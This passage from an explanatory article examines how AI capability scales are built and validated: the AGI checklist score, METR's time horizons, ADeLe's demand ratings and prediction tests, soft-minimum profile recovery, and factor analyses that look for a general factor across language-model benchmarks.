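| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now well behind the best, so these totals are mainly useful as examples of how the score works. GPT-5's 57% is the share of the checklist's points it earned. It doesn't mean GPT-5 outperformed 57% of adults or could do 57% of their work, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation.

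"A Definition of AGI" weights its domains equally to prioritise breadth, but the total then depends on where it draws the lines between domains. Two alternatives that are not obviously wrong would change GPT-5's score of 57%. Merging the two kinds of long-term memory into one domain, and weighting the resulting nine domains equally, would raise it to 61%. Counting memory storage twice would lower it to 52%.

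Adding the domain scores also lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90%, the same as a system with 90% in every domain. The memory storage score is more informative here than the total, because the first system could not retain anything it learned on the job and so could not do many jobs that the second could.

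A score of 100% is supposed to represent a well-educated adult, but many such adults would not earn it. Two of the sample questions ask about the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. The scale also does not measure ability above that level. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a much better mathematician would score no higher. More fundamentally, a test designed for people may measure something else in software.

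### The time a skilled person needs

The evaluation nonprofit METR grades tasks by how long they take people. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. It is calculated in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records the average time of the successful attempts. If nobody succeeded, it estimates the time.
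2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's horizon.

This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the demand level and the logarithm of the horizon as the capability. Suppose a model has a 4-hour horizon and its curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time. It should complete 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needs 80% reliability could trust it only with tasks that take a person up to about 48 minutes. The horizon measures how long a person would take on a task, not how long the model works on it.

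METR (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour.

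METR needed new tasks because most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. If a model passes nearly all of them, its horizon has to be extrapolated beyond the longest tasks. Longer tasks extend the range that can be measured without extrapolation, but they are harder to time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates.

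#### How firm are the hours?

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that people often fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become 12 or 62.

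An error that affects all tasks equally does not change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same number, but an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR tended to give the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

#### What makes a task long?

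The time a task takes a person depends on several demands at once. Copying 400 receipts into a spreadsheet and finding one obscure bug in an unfamiliar program might each take a day, so a scale based on human time would put them at the same level. But copying the receipts requires little beyond persistence and accuracy, while finding the bug requires working out how the program behaves. ADeLe rates these demands separately, with volume on one scale and logical reasoning on another.

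If the time humans need for a task were a good measure of its difficulty for AI, each doubling of that time should make tasks harder by about the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating difficulty from the systems' results. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

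The kind of task also matters. METR's November update included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon therefore applies to tasks like those METR used, and a model may fail at much shorter work of another kind.

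### Is progress linear or exponential?

ECI scores and time horizons rise and fall together. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months, not far from the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found.

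The same progress therefore looks like a straight line on one scale and exponential growth on the other. Epoch AI says equal ECI differences should in theory be equally impressive, but this equality comes from the choice of formula. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so none can show whether capability itself is growing exponentially or slowing down.

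Some comparisons avoid this problem. For example, the number of months one developer is behind another doesn't depend on the scale's unit, only on the dates when each reached the same level. Stretching the scale would widen the gap between the developers on that scale but wouldn't change those dates.

Converting one scale into another is riskier. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours, and the horizon doubles every 5 points. A model at 173, which is 23 points above GPT-5, would therefore have a horizon of about 73 hours, but the longest that METR measured in November was 27 hours. METR may not have tested the model at 173, but the formula may also no longer be accurate.

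Conversions look even less accurate when compared with everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than benchmark tasks, but with a gap this large, a converted horizon can't be read as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI.

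| Scale | Unit | Zero point | Ceiling | When a new model is added | When a new task or benchmark is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | A twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | Arbitrary | None in principle, but a model needs four scores between 10% and 90% | Any old score except the two anchors can shift | Any old score except the two anchors can shift |
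| Average of benchmark scores | One percentage point | 0% on every test | 100% on every test | Old scores stay the same | Every model has to take it, and every average can change |
| Google DeepMind's percentiles | 1% of the human sample | Outperforms nobody in the sample | Outperforms everyone in the sample | Old scores stay the same | People and systems both have to take it, and percentiles can change |
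| AGI score | 1% of the checklist's points | None of the listed abilities | Every listed ability | Old scores stay the same | Other abilities lose weight to make room for it |
| METR's time horizon | Minutes or hours of skilled human time | Zero minutes, which a logarithmic scale never reaches | The longest tasks with a reliable human time | Old horizons stay the same | METR has to establish a human time, and horizons can change |

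## How is a capability scale validated?

To trust a capability profile, a reader has to trust the demand ratings, the formula that turns results into levels, and the names on the scales. Researchers check these mainly by comparing different raters' ratings, testing whether the formula recovers the known levels of simulated systems, and using the ratings to predict results on new items.

### Agreement between raters

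A rubric is of little use if two raters who apply it to the same question choose different levels. To check the ADeLe rubrics, Zhou and colleagues compared ratings from three language models with 900 ratings that a group of people had reached by consensus. They measured agreement with rWG, an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random choices would produce. It is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they choose at random.

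GPT-4o, which rated the whole battery, had an average agreement with people of 0.86. The average was 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. For these two models, agreement was lowest on knowledge of formal sciences, at 0.67 and 0.54 respectively.

These figures are less impressive than they look. With the usual formula for six levels, two raters who differ by exactly one level on every question score 0.83. The index also tends to be high when most questions are at similar levels. If every question were at level 0 or 1, two raters who chose between those levels by tossing a coin would score 0.91, although their ratings would not show which questions demand more.

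Prunty and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities relevant to work and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash apply them to items from 22 benchmarks. They dropped a capability if the two models' ratings had a rank correlation below 0.30 and a second agreement statistic was also below 0.30. These are some of the results:

| Capability | Correlation between the two raters | Ratings within one level of each other |
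|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.81 | 88% |
| Language | 0.46 | 96% |
| Cognitive flexibility | 0.40 | 74% |
| Working memory | 0.39 | 77% |
| Attention and inhibitory control (dropped) | 0.09 | 79% |
| Prospective memory, or remembering to do what one planned (dropped) | −0.03 | 82% |

The two models had almost no agreement about which items demand more attention, and a graded scale depends on that ordering. Attention's better result in the last column therefore doesn't make it a better scale than working memory.

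The items still require attention after it is dropped from the profile. If a system fails because its attention lapses, the formula will attribute the failure to some other capability, much as failures caused by a green screen were attributed to lava in the blind test by Burden and colleagues.

#### Repeating the ratings

A rater should also rate the same question consistently. Zhou and colleagues reshuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, which should not change what the questions demand, and had GPT-4o rate them again. Agreement with its earlier ratings averaged 0.92 but was only 0.74 on everyday knowledge.

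As with any measure, reliability doesn't guarantee validity. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model scored consultation documents on three scales from 0 to 5, including one for concern about safety. The scores from five separate runs correlated at more than 0.99, but the model could have misread the documents the same way each time.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) compares a scale of hateful speech built from people's ratings with one built from language models' ratings. The milder items, such as disrespect and insult, had similar spacing on both. But "hate speech" sat lower on the models' scale than on the human one and "dehumanize" sat higher, so the same score would mean different things on the two scales.

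### Language models rating tests for language models

The method may be circular when a language model rates the questions that language models answer. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) compares a model that scores its own survey answers to a student who grades their own exam. The model's ratings may be consistent only because the same biases shaped both the answers and the scores.

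Prunty and colleagues reply that the two roles are separate, because the rater applies a rubric that people wrote and doesn't answer the question or judge an answer. They cite earlier work in which language models agreed well with human experts on such tasks. They also averaged the ratings of two models from different companies, which reduces the effect of either one's biases. For example, GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, and Gemini gave higher ones for semantic memory (memory for facts).

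Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's ratings favoured GPT-4o. If they did, GPT-4o's results should be harder to predict from another model's ratings, but they were almost as predictable from DeepSeek-V3's ratings as from its own.

They also asked whether GPT-4o tends to fail the questions on which its ratings differ from people's. The correlation averaged −0.06 across the 18 scales, which they take as little or no association. But the correlations ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences, so positive and negative values partly cancelled out in the average. With about 50 questions per scale, chance alone would produce about one correlation beyond ±0.28 among the 18, and there were five. The rating differences and the failures may therefore be linked on a few scales.

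Zhou and colleagues also found that whenever GPT-4o's rating differed from the human consensus by two or more levels, GPT-4o's rating was the higher one. For example, people rated "What are the results of fertilization?" 0 for applied sciences, while GPT-4o rated it 4. Using more questions doesn't average out errors that are all in the same direction.

The replies deal fairly well with favouritism by a single model, but less well with mistakes that language models share. Models trained on similar text might all underrate a question because its wording is familiar, and adding another model as a rater would not expose this. Comparing the models' ratings with people's could expose it, but the people who rated ADeLe's questions also co-wrote the paper. Ratings from outsiders who had only the written rubrics would be a stronger test.

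### Recovery of known profiles

Good ratings still have to be turned into capability levels. Like Burden and colleagues, Prunty and colleagues tested their formula on simulated systems, whose true levels are known:

1. They invented 20 agents and gave each a random level on every capability, mostly between 2 and 4.
2. For each agent, they calculated the chance of success on each of 19,535 items and drew a pass or a failure at random.
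3. They gave the results and the demand ratings to the software, which estimated the agent's levels.
4. They correlated the estimates with the true levels across the 20 agents.

The model is a measurement layout, the type of Bayesian model that Burden and colleagues used for agents in an arena.

#### Why 16 capabilities became eight

Prunty and colleagues dropped two capabilities and kept 16, but the demands for many of those 16 rose and fell together across tasks. When demands vary together, test results can't show which capability is weak. For example, if every small reward were far away, a system that failed to reach them might have weak sight or weak navigation.

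They therefore grouped capabilities with closely correlated demands, cutting the groups at a correlation of about 0.5, and averaged the ratings within each group:

| Capability in the profile | What it combines |
|---|---|
| Episodic memory | Kept separate |
| Semantic memory | Kept separate |
| Language | Kept separate |
| Object permanence | Kept separate |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind; perceiving emotions |
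| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning; recognising what things can be used for |
| Information integration and control | Working memory; cognitive flexibility; metacognition; pattern recognition |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning; procedural memory; mental simulation; spatial reasoning |

The groups reflect which demands occur together in these items, and Prunty and colleagues don't claim that the capabilities themselves are alike. A battery with more mazes and fewer schedules might have separated spatial reasoning from planning. In this battery, a system that navigates well but plans badly would get a single level for both.

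#### The soft-minimum rule

The model also needs a rule for combining an item's demands. For each capability that an item demands, the *margin* is the system's level minus the demand level. A system whose strengths fully make up for its weaknesses would succeed according to the average margin. If nothing can make up for a weakness, only the smallest margin matters. Prunty and colleagues use a *soft minimum*, which lies between the two:

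combined margin = −(1 / temperature) × log(average of exp(−temperature × margin))

chance of success = S(intercept + combined margin)

S is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. The *temperature* sets how much the weakest capability dominates. Near 0, the rule becomes a plain average, and at very high values it uses only the smallest margin. The *intercept* raises or lowers the chance of success on all items.

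Take an invented item that demands level 2 of instrumental reasoning and level 3 of semantic memory. A system with levels 1.22 and 5.59, the averages that Prunty and colleagues found for six real systems, has margins of −0.78 and 2.59. With a temperature of 1, the two exponentials are exp(0.78) = 2.18 and exp(−2.59) = 0.075. Their average is 1.13, its logarithm is 0.12, and the combined margin is −0.12. If the intercept is 0, the three rules give very different predictions:

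| Rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths compensate for weaknesses (plain average) | 0.91 | 71% |
| Soft minimum with temperature 1 | −0.12 | 47% |
| The weakest capability decides | −0.78 | 31% |

The soft minimum can make an item seem easier when a demand is added. If the item demanded only instrumental reasoning, the system's chance of success would be 31%. Adding a demand for factual knowledge, which the system easily meets, raises it to 47%. Multiplying the chances of meeting each demand, as Burden and colleagues do, avoids this problem and gives 31% × 93%, or 29%.

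#### What the simulation established

Prunty and colleagues repeated the simulation at several temperatures. They adjusted the intercept each time so that the agents passed 60% of items on average.

| Temperature | Average correlation between true and estimated levels | Worst capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

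They chose a temperature of 1 because its worst result was better than the worst result at any other temperature they tried. At that temperature, the typical error was 0.34 of a level, compared with about 0.6 if they had guessed the average level for every agent. The results therefore contain a good deal of information about each capability, but far from enough to determine it exactly.

Under the plain average, the worst results were for information integration and control, language, and semantic memory, which almost every item demands. Language was a particular concern because 97% of the items demand it at level 1 or 2. When items always demand a capability at about the same level, its effect is hard to separate from everything else. The soft minimum helps because a weak capability then affects the results more clearly.

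At every temperature, the simulated agents followed the rule that the software assumed. The test therefore shows that the software can work backwards from results to levels if the rule is true. It provides no evidence that real systems follow the rule, as Prunty and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the temperature that made simulated profiles easiest to recover, and it may not be the one that best describes a language model.

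A wrong rule could distort capability estimates more than the error of 0.34 suggests. Suppose that success depends only on the weakest capability, so the system above passes 31% of items like the invented one. Even with the right level for semantic memory, fitting this rate with the soft minimum would give a margin of −1.46 for instrumental reasoning instead of −0.78, which puts the capability about two-thirds of a level too low. Fitting it with a plain average would put the capability more than three levels too low. Prunty and colleagues could compare the rules by checking which one best predicts real systems' results on items left out of the fit, but they leave tests of the rule on real tasks to future work.

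#### Why the intercept matters

A profile has a *shape*, which is the pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and an *overall level*, which is the average across capabilities. The software recovered shape well (r = 0.92) whether or not each agent had its own intercept, but with separate intercepts it barely recovered overall level (r = 0.12).

The formula adds the intercept to the combined margin, so a lower intercept can offset higher capabilities. An agent with levels 3 and 4 and an intercept of 0 has the same chance of success on every item as one with levels 4 and 5 and an intercept of −1, so no set of results can distinguish them. When Prunty and colleagues estimated a single intercept for all 20 agents, an agent that passed more items had to be assigned higher capabilities, and the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98.

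That figure also depends on the assumption that all agents have the same intercept, which was true in the simulation but may not be true of real systems. Davinci-002, the older OpenAI model, often repeats a question instead of answering it, so it would do badly whatever the question demanded. A separate intercept for davinci-002 could account for this, whereas a shared one would lead to low estimated levels on every capability.

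Sharing an intercept also makes overall levels depend on which systems are in the study. Adding or removing systems can shift every system's overall level, so Prunty and colleagues warn against comparing overall levels from separate fits. The demand levels stay fixed, but the shared intercept brings back some of the dependence on a group of systems that Burden and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### The profiles of six real systems

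Prunty and colleagues then applied the model to six systems from Google and OpenAI:

| System | Items passed | Average level | Highest capability | Lowest capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3% | 3.70 | Semantic memory, 6.25 | Object permanence, 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.4% | 3.38 | Semantic memory, 6.12 | Object permanence, 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 61.8% | 2.88 | Semantic memory, 6.34 | Object permanence, −0.10 |
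| GPT-5-nano | 56.0% | 2.75 | Semantic memory, 6.17 | Object permanence, −0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.7% | 2.79 | Semantic memory, 5.73 | Action planning and simulation, 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8% | 2.58 | Social cognition, 4.32 | Instrumental reasoning, −0.51 |

Averaged over the six systems, scores were highest for semantic memory (5.59) and lowest for object permanence (0.29). Scores varied more between capabilities than between systems. The best system stood out mainly in action planning and simulation, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37.

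The 5.3-level gap between semantic memory and object permanence is questionable. This is a 200-fold difference on the ratio scale that Prunty and colleagues use, yet the systems passed 59% of the items that demand semantic memory and 46% of those that demand object permanence. The formula must fit this modest difference while accounting for all the other demands, so the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the formula is right.

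The recovery test also didn't cover levels of 6 for semantic memory or 0 for object permanence, because no simulated agent had a level above 4.60 or below 1.08 on any capability.

The items also limit the top of the scale. None reached demand level 5 on any of the eight capabilities, and only 7% of those that demand semantic memory were at level 4, so a level of 6 is an extrapolation. Prunty and colleagues attribute the lack of level 5 items to the benchmarks, but their averaging probably contributed. To round to level 5, an item's ratings must average at least 4.5 across both raters and, for merged capabilities, across up to four rubrics.

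For object permanence, at the bottom, the problem may be the label. Most of the items are text, so "object permanence" here means keeping track of people and things that a text has stopped mentioning or that someone in it cannot see. Items that demand this may share some other difficulty that no rubric covers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fewest items but had by far the highest level for object permanence, at 1.58. This could be a real strength, or the scale could be measuring something else.

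### Prediction of unseen results

Prediction is a harder test because it uses real systems and the predictions can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a standard program that combines many decision trees, for each of the 15 language models they studied, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The inputs were the question's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability (the chance that a guess would be wrong), but not the question itself.

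They used two measures to test the predictions on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks absent from the training data, and on whole benchmarks absent from it.

*Discrimination* is how well the predictions separate passes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model passed had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen question it failed. Random predictions score about 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

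*Calibration* is how closely the predicted chances match actual success rates. If a model passes 66% of the questions that the program gave it a 70% chance of passing, the error for that group is 4 percentage points.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on models that passed more questions. Zhou and colleagues compared the ADeLe ratings with simpler ones, including two existing schemes for classifying tasks. Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational goals from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, and Miller and Tang's scheme sorts uses of language models, such as summarising or looking things up.

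| Information about each question | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ADeLe ratings and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Bloom's taxonomy and general difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang's scheme | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Miller and Tang's scheme and general difficulty | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |

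(Two captions in the supplement seem to swap the results for new tasks and new benchmarks. The order here is the one that fits the other tables.)

ADeLe predicts best in every comparison, but its advantage over a single difficulty rating falls from 0.109 on new questions to 0.048 on new benchmarks, where prediction would be most useful. A random forest can learn patterns specific to one benchmark, such as the combination of ratings typical of its hardest questions, and these don't help it predict results on a benchmark that wasn't in its training data.

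Calibration held up better, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points on new tasks and 3.8 on new benchmarks, where the simpler schemes had errors of 6 to 10 points. On familiar tasks, ADeLe was also much better calibrated than two black-box predictors, one based on word vectors and one on a Llama model. Calibration alone is a weak test, though, because a program that gave every question the model's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated on familiar tasks without identifying which questions the model was more likely to get right.

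The choice of rater made little difference. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings in place of GPT-4o's, AUROC was 0.835 on new questions and 0.739 on new benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B's ratings, it was 0.803 and 0.714. For GPT-4o's results on new questions, AUROC was 0.881 with GPT-4o's ratings and 0.876 with DeepSeek-V3's.

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.881, which is not the share of correct predictions. The AUROC also applies to new questions from familiar tasks, not to new tasks.

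#### Predicting from the capability levels

The random forests learned from demand ratings and past results, without using the capability levels. Their success is therefore evidence for the ratings, but only indirect evidence for the profiles.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the profiles with a simpler method that needs no training. For each scale, it subtracts the task's demand from the model's level and uses the Rasch curve to convert the difference into a probability of success. It then averages the 18 probabilities together with the probability of guessing correctly. The best of the three kinds of average they report had an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 10.6 points.

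That is well below the random forest's 0.838 on new questions, and only slightly better than what a random forest achieved with a single difficulty rating. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the profiles, since the simpler method can't adjust to the data. But anyone who compares a published profile with a task's demands is doing something closer to the simpler method than to the random forest.

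#### Which ratings carry the prediction

To see which inputs matter, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much the predictions suffered. The six most important were knowing what one knows, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. They also retrained the random forests on smaller sets of inputs:

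| Inputs | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

On new benchmarks, adding the other 13 inputs to the best six improved prediction by only 0.005. A profile with 18 scales may still be useful for describing a system, but these results give little reason to think that prediction requires so many.

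The last row fits less well with the idea that capabilities explain success. It uses only how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess, yet it does better on new questions than the single difficulty rating. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many features of benchmarks make questions harder without demanding more of the capability under test, and that designers should control for them.

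Importance also varied between families of models. Logical reasoning ranked second for the Llama models but wasn't in the top ten for the DeepSeek models. The difference may be real, because the DeepSeek models had reasoning training. But shuffling can also understate the importance of an input that overlaps with another. Demands for logic and abstraction usually go together, so when one rating is shuffled, a random forest can partly rely on the other.

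If a scale is valid, success should fall as the demand it measures rises. Zhou and colleagues checked this for each scale, using only questions on which that demand was the highest or tied for highest. Success fell as expected on every scale except spatial and physical reasoning. They attribute weak results on this and three other scales to a shortage of suitable questions. Until the spatial and physical reasoning scale has more of them, a model's level on it deserves less trust than the rest of the model's profile.

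### Do good predictions make the capabilities real?

The accuracy of ADeLe's random forest can't establish that a column measures what its name describes. The forest uses only the numbers in each column, so its predictions would stay the same if the "logical reasoning" column were renamed "patience".

The most important input, ADeLe's scale for knowing what one knows, could have a misleading name. The scale rates how much a question requires a system to recognise the limits of its knowledge. People and models tend to make confident mistakes on hard questions of every kind, so a rater might give a high level to almost any hard question. The ratings would then predict failure well because they measure general difficulty, and improving a model's awareness of its own limits would not necessarily help it pass those questions.

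Better evidence would come from results that only the named capability should produce. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* recommends checking whether a rating correlates more strongly with an outside measure of its target than with measures of related capabilities. In ADeLe, for example, a model's level in logical reasoning should predict its score on a separate logic test better than its level in natural science does. Researchers could go further by rewriting questions to require more logic, but no more knowledge, without making them longer or harder to read. Scores should then fall most for models with low logic levels.

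Ratings can also be compared with human results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) takes questions with known human success rates, rates them with the ADeLe rubrics, and uses a language model to help estimate how the world's population would do on them. These estimates could help correct levels that don't match the share of people who can answer. But they are only as accurate as the model's assumptions about people who never took the test.

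Independent replication would also help, since most of the follow-up work comes from people who helped to create ADeLe. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, the study by Prunty and colleagues, and the work of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues all share authors with ADeLe. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used ADeLe's ratings to predict a model's success before it answers. These studies show that the rubrics can be reused, but they do not establish whether a separate team, with its own raters, questions and models, would find the same capabilities behind the results.

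## Do AI systems have a general factor?

ADeLe and the measurement layouts start from someone's judgement of what each item demands, whereas factor analysis uses only the scores. Researchers use it to look for capabilities by examining how scores on different tests rise and fall together across subjects, as in the studies of mice and primates. Here the subjects are language models and the tests are benchmarks.

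The raw material is a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers then do four things:

1. They correlate every pair of columns.
2. They look for a small number of factors that could reproduce these correlations.
3. They decide how many factors to keep. A common check is to shuffle each column separately, which destroys any real link between benchmarks, and to keep only the factors that explain more variance than those from the shuffled tables.
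4. They name each factor after the benchmarks that load most heavily on it.

The names are the researchers' own interpretation, and a different set of benchmarks could produce different factors.

### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Larger models scored higher on all three. Models trained to follow a user's instructions (instruction tuning) scored higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling, so a change that helps one ability may harm another.

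Twenty-nine models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly. A Bayesian method better suited to small samples gave similar results, but the sample also lacked variety, since three companies had made 21 of the 29 models. Two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.1 and 3.6 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly describes how they differ from the other 27.

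Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. They found one general factor that explained about 66% of the variance, plus a weaker factor that combined reading with subject knowledge. The model they had expected, with four groups of abilities borrowed from research on human intelligence (reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects), did not fit. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

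Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. The models' scores had a median reliability of 0.97, partly because half of the 12 tests had more than 500 questions. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of subtests in a leading human intelligence test at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting the human correlations for this measurement error raises them to about 0.6, still below the models' 0.73. The tests were also more alike than those in a human battery. None was spatial, and three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were practically the same test.

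Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence because they define intelligence in terms of performance on new tasks. Models trained on vast amounts of text may instead show *achievement*, or skill they have already acquired. Ilić and Gignac left open which of the two their factor reflects, although later writers have cited the study as evidence for achievement.

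### Larger factors in 2026

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) collected the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

They also adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes (Raven's matrices), searching boxes for tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. They gave these to only ten models. A model's overall score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, so the tests ranked the models in much the same order as the benchmarks did. The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of 0.09.

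The correlation of 0.09 might mean that visual reasoning lies largely outside the general factor, but a sample of ten models is too small to establish this. The result is compatible with true correlations from about −0.57 to 0.68. The visual reasoning tests were also not part of the factor analysis, so their loadings are unknown.

In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) looked for a general factor in creativity. They tested 83 models on 67 collections of text tasks and averaged the results within six domains, including humour, storytelling and scientific ideas. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance between domains. The factor remained when they used only tasks that a formula could score, so it does not merely reflect how language models scored the other answers. Averaging many tasks within each domain probably raised the percentage, because it cancels out much of the variation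 specific to each task.

Across five tasks that both people and models took, creativity was more general in models than in people. A person who writes good metaphors may be mediocre at product design, but such uneven ability was less common among models.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance in scores across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

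The largest sample comes from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, in which Ryan Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. These percentages are not all shares of the same thing:

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | All variance |
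| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | All variance |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 domain averages | 81.5% | All variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | All variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | Only the variance that five factors explain together |

The percentage of variance explained also depends on the technique, since principal component analysis gives higher figures than factor analysis. With an average correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests, as in the study by Ilić and Gignac, the first principal component would explain about 75% of the variance.

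### When every score rises over time

Recent language models do much better than early ones on almost every task. When both are tested together, this alone can produce a strong general factor, even if the skills behind the scores are unrelated.

In this invented example, developers release two models a year and test each on three benchmarks:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Law | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
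| A | 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 2 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 2 | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| E | 3 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| F | 3 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| G | 4 | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| H | 4 | 70% | 70% | 90% |

The average on every benchmark rises from 20% to 80% over the four years, and each model scores 10 points above or below its year's average. Among models of the same year, mathematics scores don't predict law scores. The model with the higher mathematics score also has the higher law score in years 1 and 4, but the lower one in years 2 and 3. Scores on the other two pairs of benchmarks are also unrelated within a year.

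Across all eight models, however, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.83, and the first component explains 89% of the variance. If we subtract each year's average from the scores, all three correlations become exactly zero, and the first component explains only a third of the variance, the minimum possible with three benchmarks.

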